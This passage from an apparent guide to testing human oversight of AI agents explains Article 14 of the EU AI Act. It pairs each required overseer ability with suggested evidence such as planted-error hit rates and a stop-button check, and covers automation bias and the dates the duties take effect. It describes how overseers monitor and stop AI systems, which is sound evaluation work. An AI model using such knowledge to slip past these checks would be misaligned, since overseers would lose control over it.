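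Passing these checks means that the results from human overseers come from an interface whose labels and approvals worked as intended during the test. Other attacks may still work, since a tester can try only known tricks.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These systems include certain uses in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants could therefore be covered, while one that proofreads a magazine probably would not be.

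Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement. The table pairs each ability that the system must give its overseers with tests that could provide evidence that it does. The tests are suggestions, because the article doesn't prescribe any.

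| What overseers must be able to do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Hit rate on planted errors |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Hit rate when the agent confidently makes a false claim, and confidence in missed errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Questions about who wrote an item and what it means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refusals and corrections that take effect |
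| Intervene or stop the system in a safe state | The stop-button check |

For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The AI Act's wording on automation bias is weak. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. A provider might try to satisfy this with a paragraph in the manual, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the requirement is difficult to enforce and that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A test with planted errors would be better evidence than a warning, because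 it measures whether overseers catch the errors.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons. It also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, already has a guide to human oversight, but it refers to a June 2024 version of the Act, so teams using it should check the dates against the amended law.
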